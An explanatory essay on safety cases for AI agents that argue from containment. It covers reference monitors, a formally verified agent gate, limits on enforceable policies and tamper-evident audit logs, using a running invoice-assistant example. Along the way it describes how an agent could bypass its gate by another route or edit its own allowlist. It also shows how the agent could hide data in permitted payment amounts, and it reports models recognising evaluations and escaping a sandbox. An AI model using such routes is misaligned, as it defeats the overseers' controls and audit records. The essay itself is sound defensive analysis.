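# Safety Cases That Argue from Runtime Containment, and What a Tamper-Evident Audit Log Can Prove

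## How a safety case can argue from containment

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and offshore platforms, and update them from the first design work until the system is retired. A regulator or other reviewer judges whether the argument holds. Formal use began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how the method carries over to AI. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have worked out what a safety case for an advanced AI system could look like.

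Many such systems are agents. In an agent, a language model produces requests, and the software around it, the harness, carries them out by sending an email, changing a file or moving money. Each such change outside the system is an effect. One way to argue that an agent is safe is to point to its containment, the technical barriers around the model. A gate receives each requested action and allows or refuses it before it takes effect, and a written policy sets what the gate may allow. The actions the policy allows are the agent's permitted scope. An operator who argues from containment will often also have an audit log, a record of what the agent requested and what happened next, and may offer it as evidence that the barriers worked. How much the log helps depends on which step of the argument it is meant to support.

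### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence. A claim is a statement about the world. Claims near the top are too broad to check directly ("the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk"), while claims further down are narrow enough to support with evidence, which can be anything from a mathematical proof to an expert's opinion. An argument connects a claim to the claims beneath it. It may split a broad claim into parts (decomposition) or replace a claim about one thing with a claim about a similar thing (substitution). An example of substitution is arguing that a model that fails a set of test tasks would presumably fail the real task too. Decomposition assumes that the parts cover the whole, and substitution assumes that the test resembles the real thing. The paper records each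 assumption as a side-claim. It also records defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false despite its evidence.

Suppose a small firm has an AI assistant that reads incoming invoices and pays them. Its policy lets the assistant pay companies on a supplier list, up to €500 at a time. The top claim is that the assistant cannot pay anyone whom the firm has not approved. Decomposition splits this into two narrower claims, that every payment goes through a payment gate and that the gate refuses any payee who is not on the list. For the first, the bank's record of who holds credentials for the account is evidence that payments cannot be made any other way. For the second, the firm might send the gate 1,000 test payments to unlisted payees and find that it refuses all of them. The step from 1,000 test payments to every future payment is a substitution, and its side-claim is that the tests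 resemble what the assistant will really request. If the assistant also maintains the supplier list, that is a defeater. All the evidence is still accurate, but the top claim is false because the assistant can add an unapproved payee to the list and then pay them.

People who want a safety case to succeed can easily miss a defeater like that one, and so can the reviewer. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) repeats this criticism from the older safety literature and recommends that outside experts write a "risk case" against the system, so that whoever makes the decision has read both cases.

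### Two senses of "cannot"

Clymer and colleagues sort safety arguments for AI into four categories and illustrate them with a robber and a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber could not steal the diamond under any circumstances because he is an infant who cannot walk yet. In a control argument, he could steal it if he were free, but he is in jail. In a trustworthiness argument, he is free and able to steal it but will not, because he is firmly committed to the law. A deference argument relies on the word of a security service manager who vouches for the diamond. For AI, the vouching would be done by an AI advisor at least as credible as human decision-makers. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on the categories in roughly this order as systems become more powerful.

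Their inability claim is that "AI systems are incapable of causing unacceptable outcomes in any realistic setting", including on unmonitored servers with a lot of computing power. The control claim ends instead with "given existing control measures". Goemans and colleagues make the same distinction, between what a system cannot do "even absent any safeguards" and what it cannot do "given existing safeguards".

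In the scheme of Clymer and colleagues, the firm's argument that its invoice assistant *cannot* pay a stranger is a control argument. Its conclusion has the form of an inability claim, but the assistant could pay a stranger if the firm removed the gate and gave it the bank credentials. Clymer and colleagues also class isolation as control, meaning that a sandboxed system interacts with the outside world only through a few well-monitored channels.

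From here on, "inability argument" means an argument that the system cannot cause the harm while the barriers stand. An argument that the model could not cause the harm even without barriers is called a "capability-based inability" argument. A containment-based claim applies only to the deployment where the barriers are in place. If someone steals the model's weights (the numbers produced by training), they can run the model elsewhere without the gate. Clymer and colleagues therefore make secure weights a prerequisite of every control argument.

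### Inability shown by tests

In November 2024, Goemans and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) published a detailed template for a capability-based safety case. They argue in stages that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it is not good enough at the relevant work.

The safety case starts with a list of risk models, each of which combines a kind of attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the AI model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure, and the claim is that the AI model cannot raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The list is deliberately limited to the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that an AI model that cannot help with those will not help with harder ones. Proxy tasks then stand in for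 the real attacks. These are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system, with thresholds that correspond to what people at each skill level can do. Evaluators run the AI model on these tasks and have to show that they got the best out of it, by varying the prompts, giving it tools and fine-tuning it on good examples, since a low score otherwise means little. If the AI model still falls below the apprentice's threshold, that result supports the claim about the proxy tasks, which in turn supports the claim about the risk model.

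The claim has support only if the model fails the proxy tasks, and models have been passing them. Goemans and colleagues suggested Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks, as a possible source of proxy tasks. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 100% of Cybench with 30 attempts at each task. The forum post *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that it could no longer use current benchmarks to track the growth of cyber capability.

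OpenAI's documents from the same year show when such an argument stops working. OpenAI's safety framework has a Critical threshold for cyber capability, which a model can meet by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out such capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. A capability-based inability argument has to rule them out, so it already failed for Astra. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had concluded that Astra meets the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the test was contaminated, so it built another from 20 more recently disclosed flaws, and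 Astra again did much better than the earlier GPT‑5.6 Sol. Much of *Path to Astra* describes safeguards: training that makes the model refuse, limits on who can use its strongest capabilities, and monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity. In the terms of Clymer and colleagues, OpenAI had moved from an inability argument to a mixture of control and trustworthiness arguments.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 still contains a capability-based argument about novel chemical and biological weapons, a capability level that Anthropic labels CB‑2. Anthropic places the model below that level partly because it retains several weaknesses that had kept an earlier model below it. But the margin seems to be shrinking. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a November 2026 commentary, thezvi quotes a later Anthropic model's system card on an exercise with expert teams. Graders estimated that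 teams using the later model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their results without it, compared with 8.4 for teams using Opus 5.5. No team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the judgment that the model is below CB‑2 may well be right. However, thezvi objects that Anthropic has not made clear what number would have changed it.

A developer also can't keep this sort of claim true simply by leaving the dangerous skill out of training. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had no specific training for cyber tasks and that any skill it had there probably came from general gains in capability. Low scores have also become harder to interpret. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the models of the day could underperform on purpose. In November 2026 OpenAI reported in a system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*,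 that GPT‑6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT‑6 Astra of recognising when it was under evaluation. Recognising a test is far from deliberately failing it, but it weakens the inference from a low score to a missing ability.

A containment argument is meant to rest on the properties of the barrier rather than the capability of the model. For example, a gate that refuses unlisted payees should refuse them however capable the model making the request is. But the standard control argument in Clymer and colleagues still depends on the model's capability. A red team (people who play the attacker) tries to evade the barriers and fails, and the developer then argues that the red team was roughly as good at finding ways past them as the model and its users would be. Clymer and colleagues doubt that developers could still make that argument about systems whose work humans can no longer reliably evaluate.

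### The reference monitor

Computer security ran into the same difficulty half a century ago. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported the work of a panel that advised the US Air Force on computers whose users had different security clearances. "Tiger teams", the red teams of the day, had been attacking such systems. Anderson thought their value questionable. A team that got in had found a flaw, but a team that failed had established only that "the security state of the system is unknown". (No known team had failed.)

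The panel worried about a malicious user who already has a legitimate account and is free to run programs. An AI agent is in much the same position, because its operator deliberately gives it tools and credentials. A cautious safety case has to assume the worst about what the agent will request.

Anderson proposed the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of authorised uses. The list can be a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the allowed operations (read, write, execute) in the cells. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking. It must always be invoked, and any program that skips the check counts as part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standard. It must be tamper-proof, because a user who can alter the check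 can switch it off. And it must be small enough that someone can assure that its analysis and tests are complete, because otherwise nobody knows whether it works correctly in all cases.

The requirements were hard to meet. Anderson applied them to GCOS III, an operating system of the time. The hardware checked that each user's program stayed within its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, so it was not always invoked. If the whole operating system counted as the monitor, then the monitor was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too long to analyze completely, and several penetration exercises against it had already succeeded.

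Designers of AI agents now borrow the idea directly. In *Kairos* (2026), the monitor sits on the host machine where data enters and leaves, and every event in either direction passes through it. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) sets out rules for deciding whether to release a high-risk action, but complete mediation, protection of the verifying component, and the absence of other routes "remain deployment assumptions". Whether a system meets Anderson's requirements therefore depends on the particular installation.

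### The five claims

A safety case that relies on a reference monitor has to turn the monitor's requirements into claims that people can support or attack. "Always invoked" becomes a claim about mediation, and "tamper-proof" becomes a claim about protection. The monitor has to be small only so that someone can establish that it decides correctly, so the case claims correct decisions, which it calls enforcement, instead of smallness.

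The case also needs two claims that the three requirements don't cover. Anderson took the policy from the military's rules for classified information. No such rulebook exists for an invoice assistant, and perfectly enforcing a bad policy doesn't help, so the case needs a claim about scope. Anderson also warned that when a manufacturer maintains and improves software, nobody can guarantee that it contains no hidden way in. AI products change often, and a case about last month's gate doesn't cover today's, so the case also needs a claim about continuity.

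Written out, the argument has a top claim, that the system cannot cause an unacceptable effect in the stated setting, and beneath it the following:

1. Mediation: every effect passes the gate.
2. Enforcement: the gate refuses whatever is out of scope.
3. Protection: the system cannot alter the gate or the log.
4. Scope: what the policy permits is acceptable, singly and in sequence.
5. Continuity: the gate and policy in use are those that the reviewers assessed.

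Let *E* be the effects that occur, *G* the actions that the gate allows, *P* the actions that the policy permits and *A* the actions that are acceptable. Mediation puts *E* inside *G*, enforcement puts *G* inside *P*, and scope puts *P* inside *A*:

*E* ⊆ *G* ⊆ *P* ⊆ *A*

So every effect is acceptable. (To cover harm that builds up over several steps, each letter can be read as a set of sequences of actions.) Protection and continuity are not part of this chain, but they keep it true over time. The conclusion needs all five claims, so someone who is 95% sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 77% sure of all five.

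Evidence for mediation comes mostly from reviewing the configuration, including who holds the bank credentials and which network routes lead out of the machine. Testers can also try to cause an effect by some other route. A formal proof is possible if there is a mathematical model of the whole installation, but it will not cover connections added later. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes measuring "mediation coverage", the fraction of seven defined points in an agent's operation at which an implementation can intervene. An implementation that can intervene only when an action is about to take effect scores 1/7. This is a reasonable way to compare products but a poor substitute for the mediation claim, because that single point may be the one that matters for containment, and a route missing from the list of seven does not lower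 the score.

Proof can help most with the enforcement claim, because a proof about the gate's code can cover every request the gate could receive, while tests cover only the requests somebody thought to try. Most of the evidence so far comes from testing. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) surveys recent agent guardrails, and each system it covers has a fixed policy language and checker and was evaluated by how often violations occurred. A low violation rate is valuable, but it does not show that violations cannot occur. The log is especially useful for refuting the claim, since a single recorded approval of an out-of-scope payment is enough to do so.

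Even a perfect gate can enforce only some policies. *Kairos* explains that a monitor that has to allow or refuse at once can enforce only rules whose violation is visible in the events up to that moment. It can enforce "never pay an unlisted payee" but not "pay only what the firm really meant to order", because the second rule depends on an intention that nobody wrote down in advance. For a rule like that, the gate must err towards blocking honest payments or releasing bad ones. The design in *Kairos* holds an effect in a staging area and decides later, which strictly enlarges the set of rules it can enforce but does not make the intention any easier to specify.

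As evidence of protection, reviewers can inspect which files and processes the agent has permission to change, and a proof can cover the isolation mechanism if the mechanism is small enough. Penetration tests also help, subject to Anderson's warning about what a failed attack shows. Protection also depends on the model's abilities. OpenAI reported that Astra broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox in expert-led assessments before its release. An unchanged barrier that was adequate around a weaker model may not be adequate around Astra. The log is poor evidence of protection unless it is also protected, since a system that can rewrite the log can erase the traces of the change.

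Assessing an agent's scope requires judgment from people who know the setting, along with hazard analysis and simulated runs. The invoice policy allows payments of up to €500 to listed suppliers, so an agent could send one supplier €20,000 in an afternoon through forty permitted payments. A daily cap would prevent this, and somebody could then prove that no sequence of permitted payments exceeds the cap, but a reviewer has to think of the sequence first. A log of the agent's actions within its scope helps reviewers find such sequences because it contains combinations that the people who wrote the policy may not have imagined.

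Continuity is the easiest of the claims to check and the quickest to go out of date. Reviewers can compare the gate's code and policy with the versions they assessed, and the log can record which version made each decision. After a change, the old proofs and test results no longer apply automatically, so somebody has to redo them or show that the change is irrelevant. Clymer and colleagues tie a safety case to a deployment window for a similar reason, and want a new assessment before anyone extends the window.

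All five claims depend on the assumptions Anderson listed for the reference monitor: reliable identification of users, physical security, protected communications and working hardware. These and the gate itself belong to the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for the containment argument to hold. A thorough safety case also lists them and supplies evidence for them.

### An unaltered log and a complete log

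Suppose that the payment gate writes a log, and that one morning's log has three entries.

| Entry | Time | Request | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02 | Pay Harlow Paper €380 | allowed |
| 2 | 09:04 | Pay an unlisted account €900 | refused |
| 3 | 09:09 | Pay Brandt Electrical €120 | allowed |

A log has integrity if nobody has changed, removed or reordered its entries since the gate wrote them. If someone deletes entry 2 that evening to hide the attempt, the log loses integrity. A tamper-evident log makes such a change detectable, typically by linking the entries mathematically and leaving a short digest of the log with an outside party.

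Completeness means that every event of the stated kind has an entry. Suppose that at 09:06 the assistant paid someone €250 by a route that bypasses the gate. Nobody has interfered with the log, so it still contains entries 1, 2 and 3, in the right order and with the right contents, and it will pass any integrity check. The numbering has no gap because the fourth event never received a number.

The words "of the stated kind" matter because this log may include every request that reached the gate and still be an incomplete record of payments. It could be a complete record of payments only if every payment passed through the gate. That is the mediation claim itself, so using the gate's log to prove mediation is circular.

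It is easy to mistake a log's integrity for completeness. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor for business agents that reads from an event store with "append-only, tamper-evident recording of all agent actions", and concludes that the monitor has "a complete, trustworthy record of agent behavior". Append-only storage and tamper evidence give integrity, but the record is complete only if the store does receive "all agent actions". That depends on how the agents connect to the store and whether they can act without it, which requires separate evidence. For the invoice assistant, some of that evidence comes from the bank's list of payments, which neither the assistant nor its harness can write to. The list shows three payments that morning, but the log shows only two.

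## A gate proved correct: the PocketFlow verification

A machine-checked proof is the strongest possible evidence for the enforcement claim, and Moon and Varshney produced one in *Containment Verification* (2026). They worked with PocketFlow, an open-source framework of about 100 lines for building agents. A developer describes an agent as a graph of small steps. PocketFlow runs one step, and the action that step returns determines which step runs next. Larger frameworks such as LangChain have the same loop at their core. Moon and Varshney built a version of this loop that acts as a gate, and proved that it never produces an effect that its policy forbids. As far as they know, theirs is the first verification of an agent framework by deductive proof.

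### An AI that may request anything

A proof about a program usually needs a description of how each part behaves, and nobody can write one for a language model. Moon and Varshney therefore treat the AI as an oracle, a black box that returns some action each time the loop calls it. The proof assumes nothing about which action the oracle returns, so the gate has to obey the policy whether the oracle is helpful, broken or hostile, and even if it has full knowledge of the gate's code.

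The one restriction is that actions are typed, meaning each must take one of a fixed set of forms. PocketFlow has four. The invoice assistant might have only one, "pay this payee this amount", with any payee and any amount filled in. A separate program, the parser, turns the model's text into one of these forms. The proof doesn't cover the parser or depend on its accuracy, because the gate checks whichever action it receives, even if the parser mistook one request for another.

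Moon and Varshney's theorem contains no term for the model's ability, so applying it doesn't require estimating that ability. The standard control argument, by contrast, needs a red team about as capable as the model.

### The theorem

The proof compares two transition systems. A transition system has states, some of them starting states, and steps from one state to another. The notation *s* –*a*/*e*→ *s′* means a step in which the gate is in state *s*, receives action *a*, produces event *e* and ends in state *s′*. The event represents an effect, such as a file read. When the gate refuses an action, the step has no event.

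The first system, *I*, describes the implementation in detail. The second, *M*, is an abstract model that is simple enough for its obedience to the policy to be easy to prove. Write *s* ~ *m* when state *s* of *I* corresponds to state *m* of *M*, and *e* ~ *ê* when an event of *I* corresponds to an event of *M*. Three refinement conditions link the two:

- R1 (start): every starting state *s* of *I* has a starting state *m* of *M* with *s* ~ *m*.
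- R2 (step): if *s* ~ *m* and *I* has a step *s* –*a*/*e*→ *s′*, then *M* has a step *m* –*a*/*ê*→ *m′* for the same action, with *s′* ~ *m′* and *e* ~ *ê*.
- R3 (policy): if *s* ~ *m* and *e* ~ *ê*, and the abstract policy permits *ê* in state *m*, then the concrete policy permits *e* in state *s*.

The soundness theorem applies to any pair of systems that meets these conditions. If no sequence of actions can make *M* produce a forbidden event, then no sequence can make *I* produce one either.

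The proof is by induction on the number of steps. By R1, the two systems start in corresponding states. Each time the oracle picks an action, R2 guarantees that *M* has a step that matches *I*'s and returns the two systems to corresponding states. *M*'s event is permitted because *M* always obeys its policy, so by R3 *I*'s event is permitted too. The induction works whichever action the oracle picks, because R2 covers all of them.

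A toy version of the invoice assistant has two actions, *L* (pay a listed supplier) and *U* (pay an unlisted account). The implementation's state is *k*, the number of payments so far.

| Action | What the gate does | Event | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| *L* | sends the payment | payment to a listed supplier | *k* + 1 |
| *U* | returns an error | none | *k* |

The abstract model has a single state, in which *L* produces a payment to a listed supplier and *U* produces nothing. Every value of *k* corresponds to that state, so R1 holds. R2 needs only two checks, one for each row of the table. R3 holds because both systems have the same events and the same policy. The two checks cover all 1,048,576 sequences of twenty requests and every longer sequence.

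Suppose a programmer adds a retry flag that turns on after a refusal and makes the gate let the next request through unchecked. A tester who restarts the gate before each trial would still see it refuse every unlisted payment. But the proof would fail, because R2 must also hold when the flag is on, and in that state *U* produces a payment that *M* cannot match.

If the flag exists but nothing ever turns it on, the gate is safe but R2 still fails, because R2 also covers states that the gate can never reach. The remedy is an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. Here it would be "the flag is off". The proof then only has to cover states in which the invariant is true. The PocketFlow proof relies on such invariants, including one that the length of the agent's recorded history agrees with its step counter.

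### The proof for PocketFlow

The policy allows the agent to read only files under a chosen workspace directory, call only tools on an allowlist, and take only a set number of steps. Moon and Varshney wrote the proof in six modules of Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks both a program and statements about it. Dafny then translates the verified source into the Python code that runs.

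That translation reduces a common problem with such proofs, where people prove things about a model and then run different code. The problem isn't fully solved, since nobody has proved the translation correct. Moon and Varshney tested the compiled Python version on mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. The guarantee covers this compiled version, not PocketFlow's original Python code.

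*Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes a different way to connect a proof to running code. It concerns the component of an agent framework that decides whether an action may go ahead when other parts of the system may be cancelling or closing the run. Three of its four verification efforts checked the same abstract model. One searched every possible order of events for a small number of participants, and its largest search covered about 75 million states in 29 minutes. Only the fourth examined the deployed code, and only for a limited number of orderings. The work still found two real defects that testing had missed, which is good evidence that proofs of this kind are worth the effort.

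### Who wrote the specification

Language models did most of the writing for the PocketFlow proof. Moon and Varshney built a seven-phase pipeline (itself a PocketFlow program) in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 explores the code and Claude Opus 4.7 writes the specification, the model and the proof. A mistake in the proof does little harm, because Dafny rejects it and the pipeline tries again. A mistake in the specification is more serious, because Dafny can check only whether the code meets the specification, not whether the specification describes what people wanted.

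A language model that can see the code might write a specification that merely describes what the code already does, and even bad code would meet it. To prevent this, the pipeline hides the implementation from the model while the model writes the safety property. At that stage the model sees only the list of possible actions and a template for the property, and later stages can't weaken the property. Moon and Varshney call this an information barrier.

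The pipeline then runs three checks before the final verification:

1. Resolution: the Dafny code must parse and have consistent types, within 30 seconds.
2. Vacuity: the pipeline strips the invariant down to almost nothing and empties the proofs. Verification must now fail. If it still succeeds, the specification demands nothing.
3. Discrimination: a language model inserts a plausible error into the proof file, and verification must again fail.

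Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline on two agents, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. They ran each agent with and without the barrier, and each of the four runs used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens. Every path through the loop passed all three checks, and Dafny accepted every final proof, taking between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds per path.

However, one of the successful results proved nothing about the agent's important action. The document agent adds documents to the list of those it has read, and it may add only documents on an approved list. The template had places for rules about file reads, tool calls and steps, but not for that rule. With the barrier in place, the language model treated each document as a tool call and proved that every one was on the approved list. That's a real result, although a reader has to know that "tool call" here means a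 document. Without the barrier, the language model had information showing that the agent made no tool calls in the template's sense, so it left the tool-call part of the Dafny model permanently empty. Dafny then verified that every tool call was on the approved list, which was true because there were none, and nothing restricted the documents.

The vacuity check missed this because it tests whether the proof as a whole requires anything, and other parts of the proof did. Moon and Varshney conclude that the pipeline also needs to check that each safety clause concerns something that can happen. Until it does, a reviewer who sees that a gate is "formally verified" should read each clause of the specification and ask what would violate it. This is quick with three short clauses. It would be much harder with a policy for dozens of kinds of action, and Moon and Varshney leave open whether their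 method scales that far.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem covers events that the loop produces. To extend it to effects in the world, Moon and Varshney need a condition they call effect exclusivity, which means that the agent can cause outside effects only through the verified loop and its typed actions. The theorem does not cover direct calls to other Python code, open network access or flaws in the operating system.

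Effect exclusivity is the same as the mediation claim (*E* ⊆ *G* in the earlier chain). Because the theorem supports enforcement (*G* ⊆ *P*) but assumes mediation, a safety case that cites it still needs separate evidence for mediation.

For example, *L3M* (2026) describes a harness with proofs in the language Lean. The theorems establish limits on what agents can do through a set of structured interfaces. The user can also choose a setting called "wild", which gives the agent an unsandboxed shell, a command line from which it can run programs freely. The theorems don't cover the shell, so when the setting is on, they remain true but no longer describe everything the agent can do.

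The interface can also include a shell. PocketFlow's tool rule checks only whether a tool is on the allowlist, so if the operator lists a shell, every command the agent runs through it is a permitted tool call and the proof is still valid. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that the guarantee weakens as the set of allowed actions grows.

Even for actions that go through the loop, the guarantee depends on a trusted base that nobody has proved correct. According to Moon and Varshney, this base includes the policy, the correspondence between modelled events and real effects, the code that hands actions to the loop, and Dafny's verifier and compiler. The rule about file reads shows why the correspondence matters. Dafny verified that each recorded path begins with the workspace directory's path. Whether such a path always leads to a file inside the workspace depends on how the operating system interprets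 it, which the proof doesn't cover.

Later designs have similar lists. In *Agenra* (2026), the core of the gate runs functions that its developers proved correct in Lean, but the Python code that passes calls to the core is still trusted without proof, as is the behaviour of external tools. The gate checks that a human reviewer has approved an action, but it can't check whether the reviewer judged well. A gate also needs accurate information. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), the host program looks up the facts a policy needs in the authoritative database, so a model's statement that the customer has agreed to an action isn't enough to get it through. A supplier list that the invoice assistant maintains itself would not meet that standard.

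Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee, unlike one that rests on the model's good behaviour, doesn't weaken as models become more capable. They are right about the theorem, and right that whether a route around the gate exists depends on the installation, not the model. But a more capable agent is more likely to find such a route if there is one. Reviewers who conclude that there is none usually do so because people looked and found nothing, which is the kind of evidence Anderson distrusted. The model's ability therefore matters when a safety case uses the theorem to draw a conclusion about a real deployment. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 was a failure below the layer that a proof like this covers. Moon and Varshney recommend combining the proof with sandboxing and a review of the unverified code.

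### Which policies a gate can enforce

Moon and Varshney claim their guarantee only for "boundary-enforceable" properties, which are rules about modelled events, action arguments and system state. These include "Read only files in the workspace" but not "Do not deceive the user", because a gate would have to interpret what the AI's words mean to enforce the second rule. *NOMOS* (2026), which describes how to turn written company policies into verified gates for tool calls, also leaves out policies about what an agent may say.

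There is a more general limit, which has nothing to do with language. In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked what a mechanism can enforce if all it does is watch a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break the rules. Reference monitors and firewalls work this way, and so does a gate that decides on each action at once. He proved that the policy has to meet three conditions:

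1. It judges each run of the program on its own, without comparing it with other runs that might have happened.
2. Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can put it right. The mechanism can't see the future, and the program might stop at any moment.
3. Every violation shows itself after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties. A daily cap of €2,000 on the invoice assistant's payments is one. The gate only has to remember the day's total, and it can refuse any payment that would exceed the cap. "Every valid invoice gets paid eventually" is not a safety property, because an unpaid invoice could still be paid later. The gate can't enforce this policy, since it can block payments but can't make the assistant send them.

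Not every safety property is enforceable either. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. A violation would be obvious immediately, but the mechanism can't prevent it by stopping the program, because time keeps passing.

The policy "The assistant's payments reveal nothing about salaries" fails the first condition. Suppose the assistant pays a supplier €312.40. Whether that reveals anything about salaries depends on what the assistant would have paid if the salaries had been different, and the gate can check only the run that took place. A gate can, however, enforce a stricter rule that rules out the leak. Schneider describes one that forbids a program to send any message after it has read a file. Enforcing this rule takes only one bit of memory, to record whether the program has read a file, but the rule also blocks every harmless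 message after the first read. A designer who uses such a rule has to decide how much useful work to give up.

Even this simple rule depends on what counts as sending. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some "buried deep within the bowels of the target", and that the definition of "send" must include all of them. This is the same requirement as effect exclusivity, stated 26 years earlier.

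Within these limits, proof can also help with the scope claim. *Tether* (2026) describes a gate whose policy takes past actions into account. A language model tries to prove in Lean that the policy guarantees a stated property for sequences of permitted actions of any length, and the alternative is to find a sequence that breaks it. *Tether* reports proofs of seven such properties for the policy in its experiments. One query it describes is whether data marked secret can reach the agent's context, the text that the model works from. For the invoice assistant, a search for a sequence that breaks a €2,000 daily limit would find the forty payments of €500 without anyone having to anticipate them, though somebody would first have to think of asking for the limit.

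### Leaks through permitted actions

Information can also leave through actions that the gate is right to allow. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can run somebody else's program on confidential data and be sure that it won't pass the data to the program's owner. Preventing the program from writing to the owner's files or sending messages isn't enough. The owner has to receive a bill for the service, for instance, and the program can encode data in the amount. It can also vary how heavily it uses the computer, so that another program can read the data from changes in the machine's speed.

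Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel and the machine's speed a covert channel, meaning one nobody intended for communication. He put shared storage, such as files, in a separate category.

The invoice assistant has a legitimate channel of the same sort. If it can choose any amount from €0.01 to €500.00, it has 50,000 options, so each payment can carry between 15 and 16 bits of information. Four payments to a listed supplier who knows the code can convey a 16-digit account number. The enforcement theorem still holds because each payment is within the policy, and effect exclusivity holds because every payment goes through the gate.

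Lampson's remedy is "masking", in which the customer, not the confined program, determines what goes into the channel. He compared it to a purchase order, where the buyer states the price in advance and the seller can only accept or decline. The firm could apply this by having the gate compare each payment with an order that an employee entered beforehand. The assistant could still choose when to pay, or which of two invoices to pay first, so the firm would have to fix the times and sequence of payments as well. Where that is impractical, Lampson suggests limiting how much information the channel can carry. If the assistant could pay only whole euros, each payment would carry about 9 bits.

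He thought such measures were feasible, but doubted that there was any rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. Proving the gate correct doesn't help find them. According to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software that is working properly, so fixing every bug in the gate may leave all of its covert channels in place.

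### What a log adds to the proof

Suppose the operator of a verified gate also keeps a log, and after a year it holds 100,000 entries, all within the policy. The theorem already covers every sequence of actions, so the log can't strengthen it, but the log does provide some evidence about the trusted base. If the compiler had introduced an error that often let forbidden actions through, a year of use would probably have revealed it, provided the log recorded what the gate actually released. A rare error, or one that only an unusual request would trigger, could easily remain hidden.

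PocketFlow's own record is weaker evidence than that. The loop records an event only if the policy permits it, and the theorem implies that the record never contains a forbidden read or tool call. Readers should therefore expect a clean record even if the agent also acts by some other route. A forbidden entry, by contrast, would mean that part of the trusted base had failed or that somebody had altered the record. The record also omits actions the loop refused, so it can't show reviewers what the agent tried to do.

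Evidence from outside the gate can show that an assumption behind the theorem is false. In the invoice example, the bank's list shows a payment of €250 at 09:06 that never reached the gate. If the gate had come with a proof like Moon and Varshney's, that payment would show that effect exclusivity was false for this installation. The proof could still be correct, but the firm could no longer use the theorem to conclude anything about its payments as a whole.

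The bank's list would be less useful against the kind of leak Lampson described. He observed that when a program leaks data, there is generally no sign of it. The four payments that carry an account number would appear in both the gate's log and the bank's list, with the same payees, times and amounts. Somebody would have to compare the amounts with the original invoices to notice anything wrong.

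## A log that shows tampering: Agent Flight Recorder

The bank's list of payments is useful evidence partly because neither the assistant nor the firm can edit it. The gate's log, however, sits on the firm's computers, where an intruder, a dishonest employee or even the assistant might change it afterwards. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a log for AI agents that lets outsiders detect such changes. The prototype, about 1,500 lines of Python, intercepts each tool call and writes an entry with eight parts: the action the model proposed, the policy check and its verdict, any human approval, what actually ran, what changed as a result, where the agent's information came from, which code was loaded, and who delegated the task. Each entry includes the versions of the policy and the code, which a reviewer needs for the continuity claim. The log leaves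 out the model's reasoning, partly because some model providers forbid customers to log it.

The cryptography is all standard. It comes in layers, and each layer deals with a kind of tampering that the simpler ones miss.

### Hash chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a short digest. Agent Flight Recorder uses SHA-256, which produces a 32-byte digest. The same data always gives the same digest, and a good hash function is collision resistant, meaning nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same digest.

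In a hash chain, each digest covers the new entry and the previous digest. If *L*ᵢ is the digest after entry *i*, *H* is the hash function and || means joining two pieces of data end to end, the rule is:

*L*ᵢ = *H*(*L*ᵢ₋₁ || entryᵢ)

A toy hash function makes this easy to follow by hand. It multiplies the previous digest by 7, adds the amount in euros, and keeps the last three digits. The starting digest is 0. Here is the invoice assistant's earlier log, with a fourth request added.

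| Entry | Request | Calculation | Stored digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €380 to Harlow Paper | 0 × 7 + 380 = 380 | 380 |
| 2 | €900 to an unlisted account (refused) | 380 × 7 + 900 = 3,560 | 560 |
| 3 | €120 to Brandt Electrical | 560 × 7 + 120 = 4,040 | 040 |
| 4 | €45 to Harlow Paper | 40 × 7 + 45 = 325 | 325 |

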